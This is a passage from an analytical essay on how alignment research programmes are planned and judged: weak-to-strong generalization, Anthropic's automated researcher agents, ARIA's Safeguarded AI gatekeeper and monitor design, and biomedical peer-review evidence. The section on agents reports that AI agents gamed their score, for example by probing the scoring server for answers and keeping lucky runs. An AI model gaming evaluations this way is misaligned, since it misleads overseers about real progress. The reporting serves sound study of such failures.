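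Students recovered the least on the chatbot task, which matters most for alignment because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depends on it. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models unless researchers improve it. I think this is the most useful finding in the paper, and reporting only the best score would have hidden it.

### How the stand-in differs from the real problem

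Burns and colleagues listed two main ways in which their experiments may be too easy. One is that they may understate the risk of imitation, in which a system gives its supervisor's answer even when it could give a more accurate one, as in the Alignment Research Center's example of a diamond in a vault. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, whereas a small model's mistakes seem harder to copy. Larger students copied those mistakes less than smaller ones did.

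To see how much this mattered, the team added a sentence to each question that stated the weak teacher's answer. The student knew as much as before but could now easily copy its teacher. The share of the gap it recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence method.

The pattern of a teacher's mistakes matters as well as their number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same share of errors in different places, and the results varied widely. Students could often learn to ignore random errors, but human errors are rarely random. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical account that fits these results. Under certain assumptions, a strong model beats its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, while a student that copies its teacher perfectly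 gains nothing.

The other main difference is that people wrote much of the text on which these models trained. The models have therefore probably seen human-level answers to many of the tasks, and the supervision may only be drawing out what they had already learned. Superhuman abilities might be harder to draw out, because no text would contain examples of them. The team tested this with an image model that had learned from pictures without labels. Supervised by AlexNet, a much older image classifier, it still recovered about half of the gap. This makes the second difference look less serious than imitation, at least for images.

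The team's wider plan for aligning superhuman AI also assumes that the strong model has no long-term goals and is not trying to deceive anyone. A model that deliberately hid what it knew would pose a different problem from one that only needed better labels.

### The Superalignment program

Burns and colleagues worked in OpenAI's Superalignment team. The team's larger goal, set out in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 on the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing to have it align more capable systems. Weak-to-strong generalization was one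 way the team hoped to train that first system safely.

OpenAI also said that, to succeed, the team would need "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community" that it had solved the problem. This standard is demanding and leaves the judgment to people outside the team, but it describes only the end of the program. The announcement included no result that the team should have after one or two years.

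Burns and colleagues suggested a nearer milestone, training GPT-4 to follow instructions well using only GPT-3-level supervision. They wrote that if their findings were never useful for current models, that would be evidence that they were on the wrong track. They also warned that alignment researchers often prioritize usefulness today over results that will hold for later systems.

The program lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. OpenAI said its other research efforts would absorb the work, Quartz reported. By August, three main contributors to the 2023 paper, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, had also left, according to Fortune (2024).

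When OpenAI started the team, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that about half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to that. One of them said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team's end is therefore weak evidence about whether its research was working. A clearer promise would have let outsiders notice much earlier that the team was not getting what it needed.

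### AI agents set to raise the score

Leike and Kirchner returned to the problem at Anthropic. With three colleagues, they tested whether AI agents could do some of the research that the Superalignment team had hoped to automate. Anthropic summarized the results in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), and Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

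Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Both the teacher and the student were small public models. The researchers' best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, and they shared their findings on a forum. They could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

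The comparison is not quite even, because at eight hours a day the two people would have worked about 110 hours between them. The agents also did much better when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point. Otherwise, they soon settled on similar ideas.

Some of their methods were ingenious. One scored 0.93 without using any labels. The student saw each pair of answers in both orders, and training rewarded it for being confident and choosing the same answer both times. Another scored 0.75 by training only on the half of the examples whose labels best fitted patterns already present in the student.

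The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a math task, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right and told the student to choose it and ignore the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, and some identified which AI model had written each program, since some models made more mistakes than others. Agents tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Some used the scoring server to find correct answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up.

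The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries that used them, but the agents kept finding new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. Even a method that uses no tricks can score higher with unlimited submissions, because an agent can keep adjusting it to suit the test questions. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat higher than the same method would get on new questions.

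### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers tried two of the agents' chat methods on math and coding, allowing themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods.

| Where the researchers tried it | The agents' best method | The second method |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, where the agents developed it | 0.97 | Lower |
| Math | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 0.47 | Worse than the weak teacher |

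The second method relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. The best method still scored 0.47 on coding, about twice the best human-tuned result.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, which was not the highest score. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did a poor job of drawing out what the larger model knew. Still, this trial was the closest the experiment came to testing practical usefulness, which the 2023 paper had treated as a check on its own research direction, and the method failed.

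A follow-up that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, made the score harder to game. Agents had no weak teacher this time. They tried to reduce one known fault, such as flattery or deception, and had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. Failing to improve on even one benchmark gave a total score of zero. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not extract answers as before, and the researchers kept another benchmark secret. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. The researchers still caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded it.

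### What a high score is evidence for

A PGR of 0.97 means that, for one task and one pair of models, the student did almost as well with a weak teacher's labels as it would have with correct ones. This was progress on a problem that the obvious methods had failed to solve, and the result on math suggests that it wasn't just a quirk of the chat data.

However, nobody could calculate the score for a system that was superhuman at the task, because the ceiling requires correct answers, and if people had those they wouldn't need the method. They would have to trust that a method that worked on small models would also work on this one. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about any plan to train AI on tasks that people can check and then use it on tasks they can't.

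Anthropic hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train AI agents for research that has no clear score, such as deciding which projects are worth doing. A hidden weakness in the agents' methods would do the most harm in that kind of research and be hardest to notice there.

The 2023 experiment on imitation suggests a better target than raising the score from 0.97 towards 1. In the agents' tests on chat, math and coding, the teacher's mistakes were still those of a small language model. Researchers could include the teacher's answer in every question they give the student, as Burns and colleagues did, and see how much of the 0.97 remained. They could also use labels from people working beyond their expertise, whose mistakes are closer to those that future human supervisors would make. Both experiments are possible with existing models, and high scores in them would be much better evidence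 that weak supervision can work when the student is good at telling its supervisors what they expect to hear.

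## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: milestones set in advance by a public funder

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned its Safeguarded AI programme in much more detail than OpenAI's Superalignment team planned its work. The OpenAI team had a four-year deadline but never said what it should have achieved after one or two years. In April 2025 ARIA published a schedule of results due between May 2026 and the end of 2027. By the end of November 2025 it had scrapped an £18 million award central to the plan, about six months before the first result was due.

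Parliament created ARIA to fund research at the edge of what is possible. Each ARIA programme starts with a director, who writes a thesis about what researchers could achieve and then picks teams to attempt it. ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI, whose first director was the software engineer David Dalrymple, with £59 million.

### A gatekeeper for AI

Like the Alignment Research Center, Dalrymple (2024) worries in *Safeguarded AI* that a model can pass every sampled test and still behave badly elsewhere. He wants a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every starting condition in a stated range.

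On an electricity grid, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid, including how demand varies and how power lines fail.
2. They write a safety specification. For example, the chance that the AI causes a blackout must be below 1 in 10,000, counting only blackouts that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing.
3. A powerful AI that nobody has to trust designs a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model.
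4. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the controller runs only if the proof passes.
5. While the controller runs, a monitor watches for signs that the real grid has stopped behaving like the model. In one version, a simpler backup controller takes over whenever the system can't confirm that its next action is safe.

Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper. It depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one.

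He split the program into three technical areas, each of which had to answer a common doubt.

| Technical area | The doubt | Who or what would judge success |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: the modeling language, proof checker and interfaces | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | For theory, how much the teams built on each other's work, plus subjective review; for software, written requirements and users' opinions |
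| Machine learning: AI that writes models, finds proofs and trains controllers | Training AI to meet such a specification would cost too much | Benchmarks from the application teams |
| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organization running such a system in practice |

Dalrymple thought that success in any one area would make the program worthwhile, and that success in all three would show a path to safe transformative AI. His largest hope was that the main players would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He estimated that this could happen only if the path took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

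In its 2024 call for application teams, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams in a first phase, then more than £8 million for the two to four best areas in a second. Possible test applications included balancing power grids, controlling railway signals, running clinical trials and managing vaccine supplies. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

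### Exams, decision points and the hardest part

ARIA borrowed much of its approach from DARPA, the US defense research agency. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the 1970s, expected anyone proposing a program to answer these questions. What are you trying to do, without jargon? How do people do it today, and what limits them? What is new in your approach, and why should it work? Who cares? What are the risks, how much will it cost and how long will it take? What midterm and final exams will show whether you have succeeded?

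Milestones, the subject of the last question, matter most when they come with decision points, which are dates when funding stops unless a team has met a condition set in advance. DARPA often divides programs into phases this way. Decision points save money on projects that would have failed, but they can also end good ones, as the earlier example of 2,000 research programs showed.

A funder also has to choose what to test first. X, Google's lab for ambitious inventions, tells its teams to attempt the hardest part before anything else. Astro Teller, who runs X, gives the example of a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal. If the team built the pedestal first, it would have something to show its boss but still wouldn't know whether the monkey could learn the lines. X applied the rule to Foghorn, a project to make fuel from seawater. The chemistry worked, but X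 ended the project in 2016 because the team couldn't see how to make the fuel cheap enough within a few years.

### How to pass every milestone and learn little

Suppose a team wants to run part of a real power grid with a gatekeeper and agrees to this list:

- Month 6: publish a modeling language.
- Month 12: release a fast proof checker.
- Month 18: prove that a controller keeps the risk of a blackout below 1 in 10,000 a day on a small simulated grid.
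- Month 24: demonstrate the system to a grid operator.

The team could do all of this without finding out whether its model describes a real grid, and the proof covers only the model. A bound on the real risk has to include the chance that the model is wrong:

P(blackout) ≤ P(blackout while the model holds) + P(the model fails)

If the model fails to describe the grid on one day in 100, the bound is 0.01% + 1% = 1.01%. A proof 100 times stronger would lower it only to 1.0001%, because the team would have improved the easier part of the work and left the harder part, the model's accuracy, unchanged.

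A better list would begin with the model:

- Month 3: write a rough model of one real region by hand and compare it with a year of records that its writers have not seen. If the grid went outside the range the model allows on more than three days, work on nothing else until the model is better.
- Month 6: replay past blackouts and near misses. In at least nine out of ten, the monitor must notice that the model no longer fits, early enough for people to take over.
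- Month 12: prove a controller safe on simulated grids of 10, 100 and 1,000 connections, and stop if the trend in computing time puts the real grid out of reach.
- Month 18: beat the operator's present software on cost and reliability in simulation, then build the general language and the polished interface.

The second item is needed because the first can't show that the model is reliable enough. Even if the model fitted on all 365 days, its true failure rate could be as high as 1 day in 120, at the usual 95% confidence. The team would need about 82 years without a failure to support a claim of 1 day in 10,000, so it needs a monitor that works when the model fails.

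ARIA's plan had features of both lists. Dalrymple originally planned to recruit application teams last, but after public feedback he moved them up to second so that users' needs would shape the tools. The teams also had to write their first models by hand, before any tools existed. But ARIA judged their first phase by signs such as a deep understanding of customers, access to data and a credible route to deployment. A team could show all of these without anyone learning whether a useful proof was possible.

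The choice of test areas also left out some of the hardest cases. ARIA wanted problems that scientists already understood in principle and that small disturbances would not make unpredictable, so that the difficulty would come mostly from the number of parts. That is sensible for a first demonstration, but a gatekeeper that protects people from a hostile AI would need a model of how people and institutions behave. Success with a grid or a supply chain would provide little evidence that anyone can build such a model.

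### The calendar

The £18 million was for a single new or existing nonprofit that would do all the machine learning research. In April 2025, ARIA first offered £1 million to help up to five teams spend three and a half months writing proposals (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025). It wanted to reduce the risk of the large award, and it warned that it might fund nobody. This was a real decision point, although it depended on ARIA's confidence in the applicants rather than on a research result.

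The full call followed in June. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) required applicants to propose a metric for each of four technical objectives, measure how well existing tools already did, and forecast how each metric would change over two years, taking into account that AI was improving anyway. This last requirement was unusually good because it helps separate a team's contribution from general progress in AI. Suppose that existing tools can prove 20% of a set of safety claims, that ordinary progress in AI will raise this to 60% by the end of 2027, and that a team forecasts 70%. The forecast is 50 points above what today's tools achieve, but £18 million would buy only 10 of those points.

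The call also listed deadlines for the rest of the program. Several were set on the assumption that the machine learning organization would exist.

| Due | Milestone | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine learning organization approves the software teams' requirements | There was no such organization to approve them |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to two to four areas | ARIA dropped this phase |
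| September 2026 | Theory teams hand over a full definition of the modeling language | Still an aim in May 2026 |
| August or September 2027 | Software teams finish, and the machine learning organization takes over maintenance | The software work continues, but ARIA is still working out who will maintain the result |
| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver products or real pilots | ARIA now wants verified cybersecurity software |

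Outsiders can no longer use most of these dates to judge the program. When each team's milestones depend on another team's work, they help with coordination, but removing one can make the rest meaningless.

### Why ARIA changed course

In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He cited measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon appear without that funding, so he saw much less value in a dedicated team.

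Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose no team. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that they could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. They called ARIA's chief executive, who agreed immediately. Since April, the written plan had allowed for funding nobody, but Dalrymple still needed a colleague to suggest stopping early.

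A change in AI capabilities and Dalrymple's judgment about what would happen next drove the decision. No team had started, so none had missed a milestone. Dalrymple doesn't mention the applicants' own forecasts, which should have contained evidence about what would happen next. It is also unclear how much the quality of the applicants mattered. In 2024, one of his open questions was whether the UK would attract strong enough teams for this work.

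Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications. It said on its program page that progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The original plan was to use a gatekeeper to get useful work out of the most capable models if they were too dangerous to release. Fewer people need a gatekeeper if anyone can use such models through a chat window.

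Calling the hypothesis falsified is too strong. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, which is close to what the hypothesis predicted. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Companies are holding some abilities back, but they use their own filters and access rules, without mathematical guarantees.

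The third change was to the program's purpose. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, became director when Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and she published a new thesis in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the new direction. One is the speed of AI progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million to the modeling and proof tools. The other is that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce software and control systems that people can verify.

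Readers can check the first reason against METR's measurements. The second is a political judgment, and ARIA never named a sign that would have shown whether agreement was getting closer. The second reason also matters more to the relevance question, because the original programme was supposed to change how people use the most powerful AI, while a verified firewall protects people whether or not anyone puts that AI behind a gatekeeper.

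The new focus reversed ARIA's 2024 decision to leave verified software out of its applications call. ARIA had reasoned that AI researchers already considered verified software possible and valuable, and it saw its job as changing people's minds about what was possible. In 2026 it made verified software its first priority because AI was making cyberattacks cheaper and because results in computing arrive faster than results on a power grid.

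Critics could fairly object that a funder can avoid ever missing a milestone by changing its goals before the first one is assessed. Because ARIA changed its goals, the programme's record will not show whether the original idea would have worked. But spending £18 million on abilities that companies were about to provide would have been worse, and ARIA published its reasons for the change. The tools should also stay useful for longer than the machine learning work would have, because a proof checker becomes more useful as AI gets better at finding proofs, while a specially trained proof-finding model may be obsolete within a year.

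### A new target every eight weeks

ARIA then went from dates set two years ahead to eight-week cycles. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, the agency said it would fund three to six "blue teams" with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. A blue team spends six weeks building a piece of software and proving that it has certain security properties. An independent "red team", which can watch the work throughout, then spends a week trying to break in. In the eighth week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

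ARIA prefers targets that form what it calls a "tractability ladder", in which the easier steps are useful even if the harder ones prove impossible. Its example is SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. A team could first verify the code that parses incoming data and the code that authenticates users, then the code that carries several sessions over one connection, and eventually a complete replacement server.

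This design addresses the weakness in the power grid example. A specification or a model can leave something out, and attackers look for such omissions, so the red team tests the least certain part of the work in every cycle. ARIA had a precedent in DARPA's HACMS program, in which formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attack. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

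A failed attack still shows less than a successful one, particularly when the attackers have had only a week and are working on several systems at once. The teams also help choose their own next targets, which gives them a reason to pick something they can finish. ARIA tries to prevent this by approving each target and requiring the ambition to grow as AI improves. It will also ask whether AI made a real difference to what a team could build and whether anyone is likely to use the result. These are sound criteria, but ARIA set no thresholds for them, so the program team's judgment carries more weight than it would have under the old calendar. (Studies of biomedical grants offer some evidence on whether close review of this kind helps research.)

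It is too early to say how well the cycles work. In November 2026 ARIA was still accepting applications from blue teams, and it said on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that it would announce the selected teams in the coming months.

The theory work has had looser review from the start. Dalrymple expected researchers to change direction every quarter or even every month, and he planned to judge them largely by how much they used each other's results. That would show whether the group was converging on one language, but not whether anyone outside the group wanted it. ARIA's *Funded projects*, a list from September 2026, shows at least seven of the theory projects as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory. ARIA gives no reasons, and some of those grants may have reached their planned end.

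### Many problems at once

The UK AI Security Institute's fund, the Alignment Project, works very differently. The institute launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities, including ARIA. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, and the institute had chosen about 60 projects in eight countries.

The institute set the research questions before it selected researchers to fund. Its alignment researchers try to write out the full argument that a given system would be safe, then look for steps that nobody can yet justify. The fund's research agenda presents these gaps as open problems for specialists in fields such as complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and interpretability. A complexity theorist can therefore work on a problem without first accepting a theory of AI risk. Applicants submitted a short outline, and those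 with promising outlines wrote a full proposal. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with extra computing power for some projects. The fund's advisory board of outside experts included Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

So far the institute has published much more on how it selects projects than on how it will judge whether they worked. It needs a shared calendar less than ARIA did because no project has to wait for another to deliver. For example, the grant on interpretability can continue even if the grant on game theory produces nothing.

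The arithmetic favors this arrangement if the aim is to get at least one success. Suppose each of 60 projects has a 5% chance of solving its problem. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

ARIA's original plan needed all three of its areas to work before it could show a complete gatekeeper. If each area had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that all three would was about 12.5%. But a working gatekeeper on a real grid would have been worth more than a solved problem in complexity theory, because anyone could have understood the demonstration, while the solved problem closes one gap in an argument that may have dozens. The 60 projects are also not fully independent, since many of their problems come from the same few arguments about how to make AI safe. If one of those arguments is wrong, a project could solve its problem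 completely and still not make advanced AI any safer, and a progress report on that project alone would not reveal this.

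## Biomedical grants compared: what milestones and peer review did to research

The UK AI Security Institute's 60 projects and ARIA's eight-week cycles are too new to show whether loose or close review does more for research. Biomedical science has better evidence because its funders have supported thousands of scientists for decades under different rules, and researchers can count citations to the resulting papers.

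### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

Most academic biologists in the US depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for one project. Applicants set out specific aims in advance, and will struggle to renew the grant if they haven't delivered much. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds people instead of projects. In the 1990s it appointed researchers for five years, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review. If it ended an appointment, it phased the money out over two years.

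*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH money. It used prizewinners rather than average NIH grantees because HHMI picks people who are already doing very well.

They then used each scientist's earlier record to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint that scientist, and gave more weight to the prize winners who looked most like HHMI appointees. They also compared changes over time instead of levels. If an HHMI scientist went from four papers a year to seven while a similar prize winner went from four to five, the method would credit HHMI with two of the three extra papers a year.

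The HHMI scientists published about 39% more papers than the adjusted comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages. They also moved toward topics that were new to them.

Azoulay and colleagues saw the flops as a sign that HHMI scientists were taking more risks. If HHMI had simply picked rising stars, they argued, its appointees should not have failed more often. But the HHMI scientists also published more. If the comparison group had written 100 papers, including 4 major hits and 10 flops, the HHMI group would have written 139, with about 8 hits and 13 or 14 flops. Flops would make up about 10% of papers in both groups, while hits would make up 4% in the comparison group and nearly 6% in the HHMI group. The flops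 are therefore weaker evidence of risk-taking than they appear, and the change of topics is better evidence.

The larger problem is that HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random. Its selection committees may have noticed promise that didn't show up in publication records, and the adjustments can't correct for that. HHMI also gave its appointees money, prestige and expert feedback along with patience, so the comparison can't show how much patience contributed. Everyone in both groups had already done outstanding work, so the results give little evidence about whether a funder should be equally patient with people who haven't.

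### Why rewarding early success discourages exploration

Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." The theory behind this comes from his coauthor Manso, whose *Motivating Innovation* (2011) describes a worker who chooses between a conventional method and a new one in each of two periods. The conventional method succeeds half the time. In Manso's illustrative numbers, the new method has a 30% chance of succeeding at first. If it succeeds, the worker learns that it is probably good, and its chance of succeeding again is 70%. If it fails, its chance drops to about 13%, and the worker should go back to the conventional method.

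Suppose a funder pays a scientist one unit for each success, and each period lasts a year. Using the conventional method twice earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 unit on average. Trying the new method first earns

0.3 + (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.86.

The scientist will therefore stay with the conventional method. If the funder pays only for success in the second year, the new method's 0.3 and the conventional method's first 0.5 no longer count, and the new method becomes the better choice.

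| What the funder pays for | Conventional method both years | New method first | Better choice for the scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in either year | 1.00 | 0.86 | Conventional |
| Success in the second year only | 0.50 | 0.56 | New |
| Success in the second year only, but funding stops after a first-year failure | 0.25 | 0.21 | Conventional |

The last row matters for any funder that uses decision points, as ARIA planned to. Ending a project after an early failure makes the conventional method attractive again, even though the funder never pays for early success.

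Manso's full model also allows for scientists who do no work. A scientist who did nothing in the first year and used the conventional method in the second would earn 0.5 under the second scheme, close to the 0.56 from trying something new. A funder can discourage this by paying extra for success in both years, but it may also have to pay for early failure. In this example, 70% of scientists who try the new method fail at first, compared with 50% of those who use the conventional method, so an early failure is some evidence that a scientist tried the new one. Under the best contract, a scientist who fails twice can earn more than one who succeeds and then fails.

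In this model, a patient funder that can judge results better than the scientist still has to share its judgment early, because the scientist needs to know whether to go back to the conventional method. The funder also has to commit in advance, because for some values of the costs, no series of short contracts can persuade anyone to explore.

Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory, where people ran a simulated lemonade stand and could either keep using a known strategy or look for a better one. Participants paid a share of profits only in the second half explored more, and were more likely to find a new strategy, than those paid a fixed wage or a share of profits throughout. The threat of termination weakened the effect.

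A promise to tolerate failure may not be enough to get people to take risks. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for experiments and told the team in charge to aim for a failure rate of 30%. In the first year only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

Exploring isn't always worthwhile in this model. Over two years it produces 0.86 successes on average and the conventional method produces 1, so a funder who cares only about those two years should prefer the conventional method. Over a longer period, a scientist who tries the new method once and then keeps whichever method looks better averages 0.56 successes a year from the second year on, instead of 0.5. That makes up for the first year's shortfall in the fifth year. Manso adds that exploring is worth more when a whole team can use what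 one member learns.

### How reviewers score novel proposals

Funders have to select unusual work before they can be patient with it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a real grant competition at a US medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine diseases. Each of 142 accomplished researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

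To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with the standard keywords of the medical literature. The researchers calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published paper. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored clearly lower than the others.

This could be bias, or very novel proposals could really be worse on average. Boudreau and colleagues think bias is more likely, because reviewers tend to misread ideas that don't fit what they know, but they say they can't rule out the other explanation. They could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty, and they had no later results to show which proposals deserved a high score.

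The experiment provides stronger evidence about expertise. Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away, probably because specialists notice more flaws. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, by contrast, the people closest to MIRI's work liked it most. This may be because Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random, whereas people who are close to an unusual research agenda have usually chosen to be. A funder who sends one program to specialists and another to generalists should therefore expect the scores to differ even if the programs are equally good.

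### Would another panel have agreed?

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess the same set of 25 applications, following NIH's procedure. The outcome depended more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. But NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the experiment doesn't show whether reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones.

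Discussion seems to help less than panel members might think. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, so a different panel would have reached a different consensus.

The largest recent study is Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, which draws on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Its measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviews when a single review has reliability r:

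k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

At Norway's national research council, a single review had a reliability of 0.23. Two reviews would raise that to 0.37, and it would take 11 to reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call good. To reach 0.75, the four funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviews per application, but they averaged between 3 and 5.

Removing unusually harsh or generous reviewers would not have reduced disagreement much, because reviewers' stable habits explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Most of the variation came from the application itself and from how each reviewer responded to it. Specially chosen experts disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that they would agree more.

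However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers for a large European Union program. Reviewers also seem to agree more often about weak applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones.

### Do the scores predict impact?

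Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared review scores with later results for more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025). This suggests that reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones.

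NIH now mostly has to choose among strong applications, though. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants in the same data with scores in the top 20%. Within that group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, a grant in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% under random selection. Only grants with scores in the top 2% stood out, and 17% of those with the best possible score led to no citations.

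Even that advantage may partly reflect reputation, because, as Gigerenzer and colleagues point out, well-known scientists attract both good scores and citations. They also cite a study of applicants near the cutoff in one competition, in which those who just won later received more than twice as much funding as those who just lost. A nearly random decision can therefore affect a career for years and look like good judgment in hindsight.

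### Lotteries and single champions

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could pick the best 20% of applications and then use a lottery to choose among them. Fang and Casadevall argue for this at greater length in *Research Funding*. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants. A lottery would save reviewers from making distinctions they can't make reliably. It would also produce the evidence missing from the HHMI comparison, because winners and losers would differ only by chance.

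Another idea is to let one reviewer fund a proposal even if the others object, as Denmark's Villum Foundation has done. This should help work that one expert strongly supports but most dislike. Open Philanthropy did something similar in 2017, when it gave MIRI a much larger grant mainly because of one reviewer's enthusiasm.

*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 biomedical grants and did not find that those that divided reviewers were cited more. But the funder had accepted only 11% of applications, based on average scores, so a proposal with one enthusiast and nine skeptics would rarely have been in the data. No trial seems to have shown yet whether awarding grants by lottery or letting a single reviewer champion a proposal leads to better research. The evidence for ordinary peer review is not much better. *Individual versus general structured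 feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes a systematic review that found "little empirical evidence" on its effects.

### What carries over to alignment research

The results on reviewers probably carry over best, since alignment funders also rely on experts to judge uncertain proposals. Most of the papers in the 2016 review of MIRI got two outside reviews. If those were about as reliable as the Norwegian ones, their average had a reliability of roughly 0.37, and reaching 0.75 would have taken about 11 reviewers per paper. The reviewer of the paper on reflection in HOL estimated that about 20 people could have begun such a project immediately, so 11 reviewers would have been more than half of them. An alignment funder should therefore trust reviewers more when they find a serious flaw than when they rank several good programs.

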